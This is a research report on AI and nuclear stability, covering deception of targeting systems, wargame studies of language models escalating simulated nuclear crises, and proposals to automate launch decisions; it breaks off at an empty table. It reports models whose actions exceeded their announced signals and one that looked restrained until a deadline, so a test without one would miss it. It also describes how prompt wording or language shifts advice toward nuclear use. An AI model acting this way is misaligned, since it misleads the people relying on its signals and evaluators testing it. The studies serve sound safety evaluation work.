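Leaders who know that an opponent can deceive their systems may stop trusting those systems. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, expect a "more jittery world" in which governments cannot tell how strong their rivals are. They describe how a pair of neural networks can be used to make fakes. One produces false images or sensor readings, the other tries to identify them, and each improves in response to the other. Armed forces could also use such methods to make real equipment look fake. An opponent who never sees a reliable example of a real launcher will struggle to teach a program to recognise one.

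Geist and Blumenthal think such deception would undermine reassurance as well as surveillance. A government that invited inspectors to watch its missiles being dismantled still could not prove that it had no others, because its rival would suspect that the dismantling was staged. Constant suspicion would also keep forces on alert for longer, at great expense, and tire out the people who respond to each warning.

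In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist uses the term "engineered multistability" for situations that a deceiver designs to have several reasonable explanations, none of which the other side can quickly confirm or rule out. For example, a commander who sees six possible launch sites, each with some evidence for and against it, may spend the crucial hour arguing about them.

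Good historical evidence shows that repeated warnings can wear people down. In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egypt massed its troops again that October, under cover of an exercise, Israeli intelligence considered war unlikely until the last hours. Egypt achieved this without AI. The Israelis had plenty of accurate information about the troops but misjudged the purpose of the build-up.

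The evidence about AI is less direct. The advisers who distrusted machines in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise were judging imaginary systems, and operators under pressure often trust machines too much. An armed force could therefore have officials who doubt every alarm and operators who follow every label, and an opponent could exploit both.

Whether paralysis makes a crisis more dangerous depends on what happens if the leaders wait. In the table's last row, leaders who ignored every double alarm would be right 91% of the time. If their submarines could retaliate after an attack, waiting would do little harm and might prevent a war. If their missiles were vulnerable, waiting might tempt an enemy to strike, and the leaders might loosen their launch rules in advance because of that risk. Geist and Lohn describe how an adversary might be tempted if it believed it had found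 a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI would classify as safe even while the missiles were on their way. That belief could start a war even if it were wrong.

### Geist's argument that deception can deter

Geist expects AI to help the side hiding its forces at least as much as the side searching for them. Many analysts fear that AI will combine enough sensor data to find every mobile launcher and submarine, which would make a disarming first strike possible. But a government that cannot trust its picture of the enemy's forces should be afraid to attack them, so Geist does not conclude that deception will make nuclear war more likely. He writes that states will "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness", and calls the tools for doing this "fog-of-war machines".

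*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a favourable review of the book, explains why better sensors may not solve the attacker's problem. Some of the data will be wrong, so the attacker needs a theory about which data to ignore. The attacker cannot derive that theory from the data alone, because doing so would require already knowing which data to believe. If the theory is wrong, more data may only make the attacker more confident in a mistake.

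A second reason is computational. If satellites detect 10 launchers in the morning and 10 in the afternoon, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the two sets of sightings. With 20 launchers, there are more than two billion billion. A good program does not have to check every combination, but the problem becomes much harder as more sightings arrive and some of them are decoys. An attack plan is useless if the launchers move again before the computer has finished.

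Lin admits that this second reason is not conclusive. The theory concerns the worst case, and most real cases may be easier. An attacker might also manage with an approximate answer, but that is less useful for a disarming strike than for most military purposes, because an attacker who misses a few launchers still faces nuclear retaliation.

The better argument is that the side hiding its launchers knows more than the attacker. It knows where the real launchers are and can test its decoys against its own sensors and software, while the attacker has to guess the results. Lin points out that armed forces have responded before to new ways of finding or stopping their weapons. Air forces responded to radar by jamming it and flying lower, and missile designers responded to missile defences by adding multiple warheads and other aids to get through.

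Decoys can also make an attack much more expensive. Geist and Lohn report an earlier RAND estimate that it would take three of the larger US submarine warheads, arriving after a ten-minute flight, to be reasonably sure of destroying one mobile launcher. At that rate, an attacker would need 150 warheads for 50 launchers. If each launcher had three convincing dummy trucks, each costing far less than three nuclear warheads, the attacker would need 600 warheads to cover all 200 targets, or would have to trust software to tell them apart.

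This argument does not depend on adversarial patches, which have done poorly in some physical tests. Decoys, tunnels and movement have a much longer record, and Iran's surviving launchers support the general claim that a determined country can keep a missile force hidden from a stronger enemy. Specialists still disagree about whether AI will change this. In one of the 2017 workshops, a group of mainly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces well enough to threaten them. Another group, including a prominent expert on the paired networks that produce convincing fakes, replied that most machine learning is inherently vulnerable to manipulation. In a more recent study, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a RAND team that includes Geist, compare hiding with finding, but they call their assessment preliminary.

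Caution also requires the attacker to know that its picture of the enemy's forces might be false. A leader who has just seen a screen with all 50 launchers marked on it may not ask how many are decoys, especially if the software has performed well in conventional wars. A hidden force deters such a leader only if somebody raises that question. Even leaders who know they are uncertain may not be careful. In CSIS's games, players who knew less about their rival's AI chose stronger attacks in the last round, although they were uncertain about the rival's technology, not the location of its missiles.

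The side that is hiding must also trust that its deception works. Geist and Lohn suggest that a country confident it could defeat the enemy's tracking could regain trust in its second-strike force, and would then have less reason to launch on warning. But an enemy that has seen through the decoys has good reason to conceal this, since revealing it would prompt the country to build better ones. Geist and Blumenthal cite the strategist Paul Bracken's observation that it is hard to prove in advance that a deception will succeed.

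Geist's argument is therefore most convincing for deception that hinders an attacker's search for targets. Deception that disrupts a defender's warning of attack is destabilising, because it can hide a first strike or imitate one. In principle, governments could use only the first kind by placing decoys on the ground and not interfering with early-warning sensors. Ground decoys are also passive, and a rival that discovers them has lost none of its ability to detect an attack.

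The distinction is harder to maintain once governments interfere with satellites, networks and the software that combines their data. When participants in the third workshop were asked how they would stop an enemy from tracking their launchers, they preferred to attack the sensors and communications rather than the AI. Some of those sensors might also warn the enemy of a nuclear attack, so a country that disrupted them to protect its own missiles could convince the enemy that a first strike had begun.

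## Do language models used as advisers escalate crises?

An adviser can make a crisis worse if its advice leans towards force, even if nobody has deceived it. This concern now extends to language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write answers to questions. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* cites reports that Palantir's Maven system includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models could still shape the advice those humans receive, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

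Researchers have mostly studied this by having models play a government in an imagined crisis. The models often escalate, but how far depends heavily on how the researchers set up the crisis.

### The first experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a 2024 experiment that Stanford HAI summarised for policymakers. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one model at a time played eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Some simulations started calmly, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear use, and Rivera's team could not find a pattern that predicted when they would escalate. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and was the only model that had not been trained further on human ratings of its answers. The experiment compared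 the models only with each other, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan, and the players advise the president on when US forces may fire. The models' advice could be more aggressive than the experts', and it changed when details of the scenario changed.

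A smaller game, described in *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), produced the opposite result. In December 2023, a human committee and the model GPT-4 each managed the American side of a Taiwan crisis. The humans threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 recommended talks and tried to limit the confrontation. The team playing China backed down against the humans but attacked Kinmen and Matsu when facing GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because there was only one game, and the team playing China was American and not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. But it suggests that cautious advice can encourage a rival to attack, a risk that a simple escalation score does not measure.

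### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

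1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far to believe its opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at the same time, so neither side could wait to see what the other did.
5. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

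The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike was 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1,000. The simulation also created random accidents. When a model chose an option numbered 125 (announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons) or higher, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. The opponent saw the higher action but was not told that it was accidental.

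At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games. This widely reported figure includes two options, at 850 and 950, that are threats rather than attacks, so actual nuclear use was probably a little rarer. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest option they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

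At low levels of escalation, Claude's public signals matched its actions 84% of the time. Once it chose actions above 200 on the escalation scale, it usually did more than it had announced, which would have misled an opponent who trusted its signals. The results also depended on which models were playing. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going above 125, while two copies of Claude, in a different scenario, crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. Testing a model only against itself could therefore give a poor idea of how it would act against a more aggressive opponent.

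### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2's median peak, the middle value of the highest levels it reached in each game, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude's stayed at about 850 in both groups. The wins in the table exclude games in which a model played itself.

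| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of games in which it reached 450 | Full nuclear attacks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1, chosen |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 2, both caused by accidents |

In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Its opponent, Gemini, had forecast a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 would have appeared restrained in a safety test without a deadline, so Payne recommends testing models under different time limits.

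The deadline may not fully explain this change, because the scenarios differed in other ways. The games without deadlines were about alliances and about rising and declining powers. In one game with a deadline, each player was told that the other was preparing a nuclear attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the player was warned of the destruction of its government and advised that "all options must be considered". Models that chose nuclear weapons in these two games were therefore partly following their briefing.

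Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. The fairest evidence for a deadline effect comes from a scenario about mining rights, which did not threaten either country's survival. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450–725 in that scenario, compared with 125–450 in its games without a deadline. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a more convincing test.

The scoring also made the last turn unusually dangerous. A player that was behind would certainly lose if it held back, but would gain territory if it took a more extreme action than its opponent. The game then ended, so the player faced no retaliation. Real leaders expect to face the consequences of their actions, although a ruler about to be overthrown might not.

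The accident rule explains both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. The model had chosen 950 (a final warning) in one game and 725 (the campaign of strikes) in the other, and accidents raised both to 1,000. In *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic on an internet forum points out that accidents could only make an action more extreme, and that the 46 accidents still counted in the models' totals. This is a fair criticism of Payne's remark that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach 1,000.

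The accidents still show why operating so close to the limit is dangerous. At 950, any accident means full nuclear war. A model that chose 950 five times, with a 10% chance of an accident each time, would have a 41% chance of starting a nuclear war by accident.

### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, a team from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested advice more directly in a benchmark published in August 2026. Specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of which are about how far to escalate a crisis. In those 76, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The team changed the country and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet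 4.5, answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, with the Chinese models ERNIE and GLM at the low and high ends respectively. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

This suggests far less escalation than Payne's 95%, but that figure is a percentage of games, while the benchmark's is a percentage of single decisions. An average game in Payne's experiment had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one strike. The different ways of counting can therefore explain only part of the gap.

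The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation, and one who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until the model gave it. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

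The models' advice depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias, and some answers about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. It raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models.

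The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether 8% or 23% is high. A set of five options also leaves out much of what a good adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

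### English and Japanese prompts

The language a question is asked in can affect a model's answer more than the facts in the question do. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game between two fictional countries. Only the country they advised had nuclear weapons, and its opponent could not retaliate. The prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and scenario 30 times.

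Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch less often in Japanese than in English. When its side was already winning easily, it recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, the rates were 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. The difference was much smaller when a launch was the only way to win, at 97% in English and 90% in Japanese. Using a language other than English did not always make launch recommendations less frequent. When its side was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended a launch in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs, but in every French and Portuguese run.

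The language in which the model reasons seems to matter most. Touchent kept the same scenario, in which Claude Sonnet was winning, and told it which language to think in:

| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The 37% figure is the most useful because it comes from an English prompt, so a poor translation of the scenario cannot explain it. Touchent suggests that nuclear weapons are more closely associated with their victims in Japanese writing. Claude's Japanese answers often mentioned moral consequences or millions of lives, although the prompt did not. In English, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs when it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 when it did not. The association is strong, but Claude wrote its reasons and its decision together,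 so the reasons may not have caused the decision.

Even without translation, adding a seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English raised Claude's launch rate from 40% in the original English runs to 93%.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the design of the test. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every language, but it never deliberately chose full nuclear war in Payne's games, perhaps partly because the opponent could retaliate. Neither result alone shows how GPT-5.2 would advise a government in a real crisis.

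### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the texts models learn from push them towards escalation. The classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. They express their doubts in private meetings, and records of those meetings rarely appear in training data.

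League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that the game itself may cause the escalation. In the first version of their border-dispute game, the AI players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When one country received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

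League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, which could be another reason the first two versions escalated less than Payne's games. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times while changing the goal and the list of moves separately. This experiment would cost little and is probably the most useful one to run next.

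If goals turn out to be the main cause of escalation, that would be only partly reassuring, because real governments also give their advisers goals, and most would want to prevail in a crisis. A staff officer who typed "resolve this on our terms" might get much more aggressive advice than one who asked for ways to avoid a war, without realising that the wording had made the difference.

Results from exercises designed for teaching are milder, though the severity of actions still rose. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with university students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability. Even so, all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students' choices also became more severe. A rise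 in severity may be a reasonable response to unfolding events rather than a fault in the model.

The models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of first-round decisions, but in only 16–33% of second-round ones. With three to six options per decision, random guessing would match the students' choices 17–33% of the time, so by the second round the models did little better than chance. Their advice might still have been good, since the students were not necessarily right, but a planner should not use the models as stand-ins for human leaders.

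### Ways to make the advice less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They used Rivera's simulation, starting from the calm scenario, and ran each version ten times. They tested Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to be hard to restrain because its developer had given it little safety training.

One change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely answer. A model that gives negotiation a 90% probability and attack 10% would choose to attack one time in ten at a temperature of 1, about one time in 80 at 0.5, and almost never near 0. The other changes added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

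| Change | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to consider how to balance goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked much better than giving it facts about escalation. The ten simulations with this request had no nuclear actions, compared with about six in the ten unmodified simulations. But with only ten simulations, the true share that would include a nuclear action could be as high as one in four. The conflicts still escalated over the 14 days, although less steeply.

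A low temperature helps only if the model's most likely answer is peaceful. If the model in the example gave attack a 60% probability, it would attack 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and almost always near 0. Elbaum and Panter note that an earlier study found large differences between models even at a temperature of 0, so adjusting the temperature cannot replace choosing the right model.

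They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support only the claim that a careful user can make a small model much less aggressive in one simulation. If a 50-word prompt can do that, a different one might make the model more aggressive, and an official under pressure may not choose the calming prompt. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, partly because its opponents came to predict its restraint. A prompt that always favours de-escalation could lead a model to give bad advice when a firm response would deter an attack.

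Asking a model the same question several times can reveal unstable advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing models with repeated runs that put the options in random order, and a planning staff could do the same before showing an answer to a commander. In their benchmark, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A commander told that a model recommended an option in three runs out of five would know to be careful, but one shown only a single answer would not see the disagreement. Repetition would not expose a bias that appeared in every run, so the staff should also ask a different model.

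### From advice to decisions

An adviser's recommendation matters only as far as leaders follow it. Suppose leaders on their own would choose a severe response in 20 out of 100 crises, while a model would recommend one in 40, regardless of what the leaders would choose. If the leaders switched to the model's choice in a quarter of their disagreements, they would choose a severe response in 25 crises. If a deadline led them to switch in three-quarters of disagreements, they would choose one in 35. A model that recommended severe responses less often than the leaders would choose them on their own would lower the number.

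Nobody has good evidence on how often leaders would switch. The West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues seldom followed wrong advice, but they were identifying aircraft, not deciding whether to start a war. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects groups short of time could feel strong pressure to accept an AI system's recommendation, even when experienced members have better ideas. It also suggests that a system used to challenge leaders' assumptions could help by slowing them down and making them reconsider.

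In the 2023 Taiwan game, GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human committee never considered. Committee members said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if a staff member or an AI assistant had raised them. None of the ideas is especially escalatory. A model that adds options to a list may therefore be safer than one that chooses what to do, though it could add dangerous options too.

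Newer models may advise differently from those tested so far. Touchent's study includes Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which were released after the models in Payne's games, but none of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Military versions may also come with their own instructions and classified documents, which could change their advice as much as a new release would. A government therefore needs to test the exact system its staff will use and retest it after every update.

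The most important missing experiment would put human teams in the same crisis, with a language model advising only half of them. The European Leadership Network has called for experimental wargames on decision-support AI in nuclear crises, and Jensen and colleagues also want studies of people and models working together. Such an experiment would need about 80 teams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in severe responses from 20% to 40%, and about 1,100 in each half to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. Few organisers could recruit that many officials, so the experiment could easily miss a small but real increase in escalation.

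## Will states hand nuclear launch decisions to machines?

Automating a nuclear launch would go further than taking advice from a language model, which leaves the decision with the government. Leaders would set the conditions for an attack in advance, and a machine would judge when they were met. The usual motive is fear that an enemy will kill the leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they can retaliate. In the 1980s that fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, the closest any country is known to have come to automating a nuclear launch.

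### What Perimeter automated

Schwartz and Horowitz and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* give accounts that fit together roughly like this:

1. Soviet leaders switch the system on.
2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they register one, the system checks whether its link to the leadership still works.
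4. If nobody answers, the system treats the leaders as dead and passes launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
5. Rockets carrying radio transmitters take off and broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear forces.

In the Soviet system, machines would look for explosions, test the link and pass on the order. People would switch the system on, and the officer in the bunker could still refuse to launch. Horowitz notes that an American system also delivered the launch order automatically once a human had activated it.

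The officer's role is the most important point in dispute. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a system that treats lost contact with the leadership as evidence of an American strike and then launches the command rockets. It mentions neither explosion sensors nor an officer. If this description is right, a communications failure during a crisis could have started a nuclear war. Horowitz reports disagreement about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. His own description draws on interviews from 1990 and 1993, including one with the retired Soviet general Andrian Danilevich. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it, but a Russian general has good reason to want Washington to believe this.

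Perimeter may have made launch on warning less tempting. Leaders who trusted it could ignore an ambiguous alarm and wait for real explosions, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. Sunlight on clouds caused a false alarm in a Soviet satellite system in 1983, but it could not have triggered Perimeter's sensors, which detected ground shaking and radiation. However, a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could have set off those sensors and cut the link to the leadership at the same moment. The officer would then have had to guess who was responsible.

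### The argument for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that new weapons leave an American president too little time to decide how to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, compared with about half an hour for an intercontinental missile. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy parts of the nuclear command system before anyone noticed an attack.

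They weigh four options. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence indicated an imminent attack. It could place missiles close enough to its rivals to give them equally short warning and so bring them to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system to detect an attack, select a response from options the president had already approved, and order it. They concede that every option carries significant risk, and write that AI's "failures are numerous".

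Their 2024 article explains how the AI system might work. In peacetime, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response without asking. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before data moved forward, and any disagreement would bring in a human.

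Manual mode has considerable advantages. Chambers and colleagues also wanted presidents to be better prepared, and a leader who has spent an afternoon thinking about an attack will probably choose better than one who first considers it with seven minutes left. Most of this benefit comes from rehearsing the decision, which requires no AI.

The difficulties are in automatic mode. Suppose three algorithms each mistake one false alarm in 1,000 for an attack. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about one false alarm in a billion. But developers would have to train them all on simulated attacks, so the algorithms might share blind spots. If all three shared one error in every 100, they would all mistake one false alarm in 100,000 for an attack. At the Cold War rate of 2,600 alarms a year, a week in automatic mode would carry about a one-in-2,000 chance of starting a nuclear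 war by mistake. A president might accept that risk if the alternative were near-certain defeat, but hardly for a routine precaution.

The president's list of responses would also be incomplete. If the list covered only large attacks and an enemy fired three missiles at a remote radar station, the system would carry out the response to the most similar large attack. A person could decide that nothing on the list was suitable.

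An automatic system might even invite an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games run by Schneider and two colleagues, in which some groups of officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of these groups launched a nuclear attack. An enemy that believed it had found a flaw in an American dead hand could be tempted to do the same.

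The proposal also caused much alarm. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised it as giving AI control over the launch button. That summary is fair to the 2019 article, in which the system would respond based on its own assessment of the threat, but less fair to the later version, in which the president picks the responses. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, dislike both vague calls for an automated system and replies that amount to "that's crazy".

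The most persuasive reply is that the United States has other ways to ensure retaliation, above all its submarines. If the worry is that the president will die, the president can authorise other people to act. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances. Delegation is also risky because an officer may misjudge the situation or exceed the order, but an officer can also notice that something is wrong.

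### Which states gain most from automation

This reply is much weaker for a country without submarines at sea. That difference underlies Horowitz's view that states confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI. Suppose one country is 90% sure that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, and automation would raise this to 95%. Another is only 30% sure, and automation would raise this to 80%. Both would run the same risk of an accidental launch, but the second country's confidence would rise by 50 percentage points instead of 5.

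The United States fits the theory well. Horowitz suggests that confidence in the country's existing forces may be one reason senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear functions.

Russia fits this pattern less well. It has a large arsenal, including missile submarines, yet it inherited Perimeter and has pursued the uncrewed Poseidon. Horowitz attributes this to Russia seeing its conventional forces as inferior to America's, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Perimeter's origins point to another possible reason. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many of which would have survived an attack, but its leaders doubted that anyone would be alive to order their use. To be confident in its second-strike force, a state must therefore trust that the order will get through as well as that the weapons will survive. Even so, Sergei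 Karakaev, the current head of Russia's missile forces, said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI study (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), reports that he thought the technology was not yet well enough understood, so his view could change.

Horowitz does not say where China belongs. Su and colleagues cite Chinese researchers who fear that AI will help the United States find China's mobile launchers. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. So far, China seems to be responding to its vulnerability with more weapons and better sensors. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035.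 A larger arsenal should reduce the appeal of automatic launch, although it may frighten China's rivals into taking risks.

Pakistan has the least time to decide. During the war of May 2025, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile struck an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to the prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its response with AI. But a faster computer could not have determined the type of warhead, because radar cannot detect what is inside a missile. It could only have applied a rule about what to assume. Pakistan would gain more from command centres that could survive a strike.

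North Korea is probably the state most likely to automate nuclear launch decisions. Horowitz names it, ahead of Pakistan, as a country that might find automation tempting because it sees itself as highly vulnerable. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify that a computer must launch the strike, and officers with standing orders could do so. Such orders would still resemble Perimeter because the loss of the leadership would trigger the launch.

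Horowitz argues that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to use nuclear weapons or turn against the regime. Automating the launch would leave fewer people between the ruler and the weapons. Stanislav Petrov may have prevented a war when he disregarded regulations and reported a malfunction, but a dictator could see an officer like him as a defect in the system. But autocrats also like to keep power in their own hands, so Horowitz expects them to be wary at first of delegating it to a machine. A ruler who fears a coup would also have to trust the machine's programmers.

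It will be hard to test whether insecurity or autocracy matters more. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and North Korea is both insecure and autocratic, so an automated North Korean arsenal would fit either explanation. Insecure countries also have alternatives, such as mobile launchers, more silos or launch on warning. These have their own dangers, but most governments have chosen them over automatic launch.

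### Giving up the power to retreat

A government could also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into giving way. It is hard to threaten a nuclear-armed country credibly, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal and the opponent knows it. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such a contest to two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, making it more likely that both fall by accident. A machine that launches automatically goes further, because its owner doesn't have to choose suicide during the crisis. The owner made that choice earlier, when it still seemed unlikely to matter.

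Automation adds the most credibility to threats that a sane leader would not carry out, such as starting a nuclear war to protect a conquest. Most opponents already believe a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so automating that threat adds the least. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore distinguish Perimeter, which they consider defensive, from an automated system that protects an invading army.

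Suppose a successful threat is worth 5 to the invader, and the invader loses 100 if the opponent intervenes and the machine fires. If the opponent backs down with probability *q*, the threat is worth making when 5*q* > 100(1 − *q*), which requires *q* to be above about 95%. A ruler who would lose power without a victory might value success at 50, and would need *q* to be above only about 67%. The risk of an accidental launch raises both thresholds. Automated threats should therefore appeal mainly to leaders who are desperate or badly overconfident that their opponents will back down.

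### The Estonia experiments

The Schwartz and Horowitz surveys tested how the targets of such a threat might respond. They polled 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Everyone first read a scenario in which Vladimir Putin, after invading Estonia, warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This first version of the warning did not mention a nuclear response.

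Respondents then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In the human version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the automated version, AI would launch the weapon as soon as Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this automated system was on. Members of the public each read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

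An explicit nuclear threat had a clear effect, with or without automation. In the first survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54% to 45%.

Automation made a less consistent difference. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

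| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
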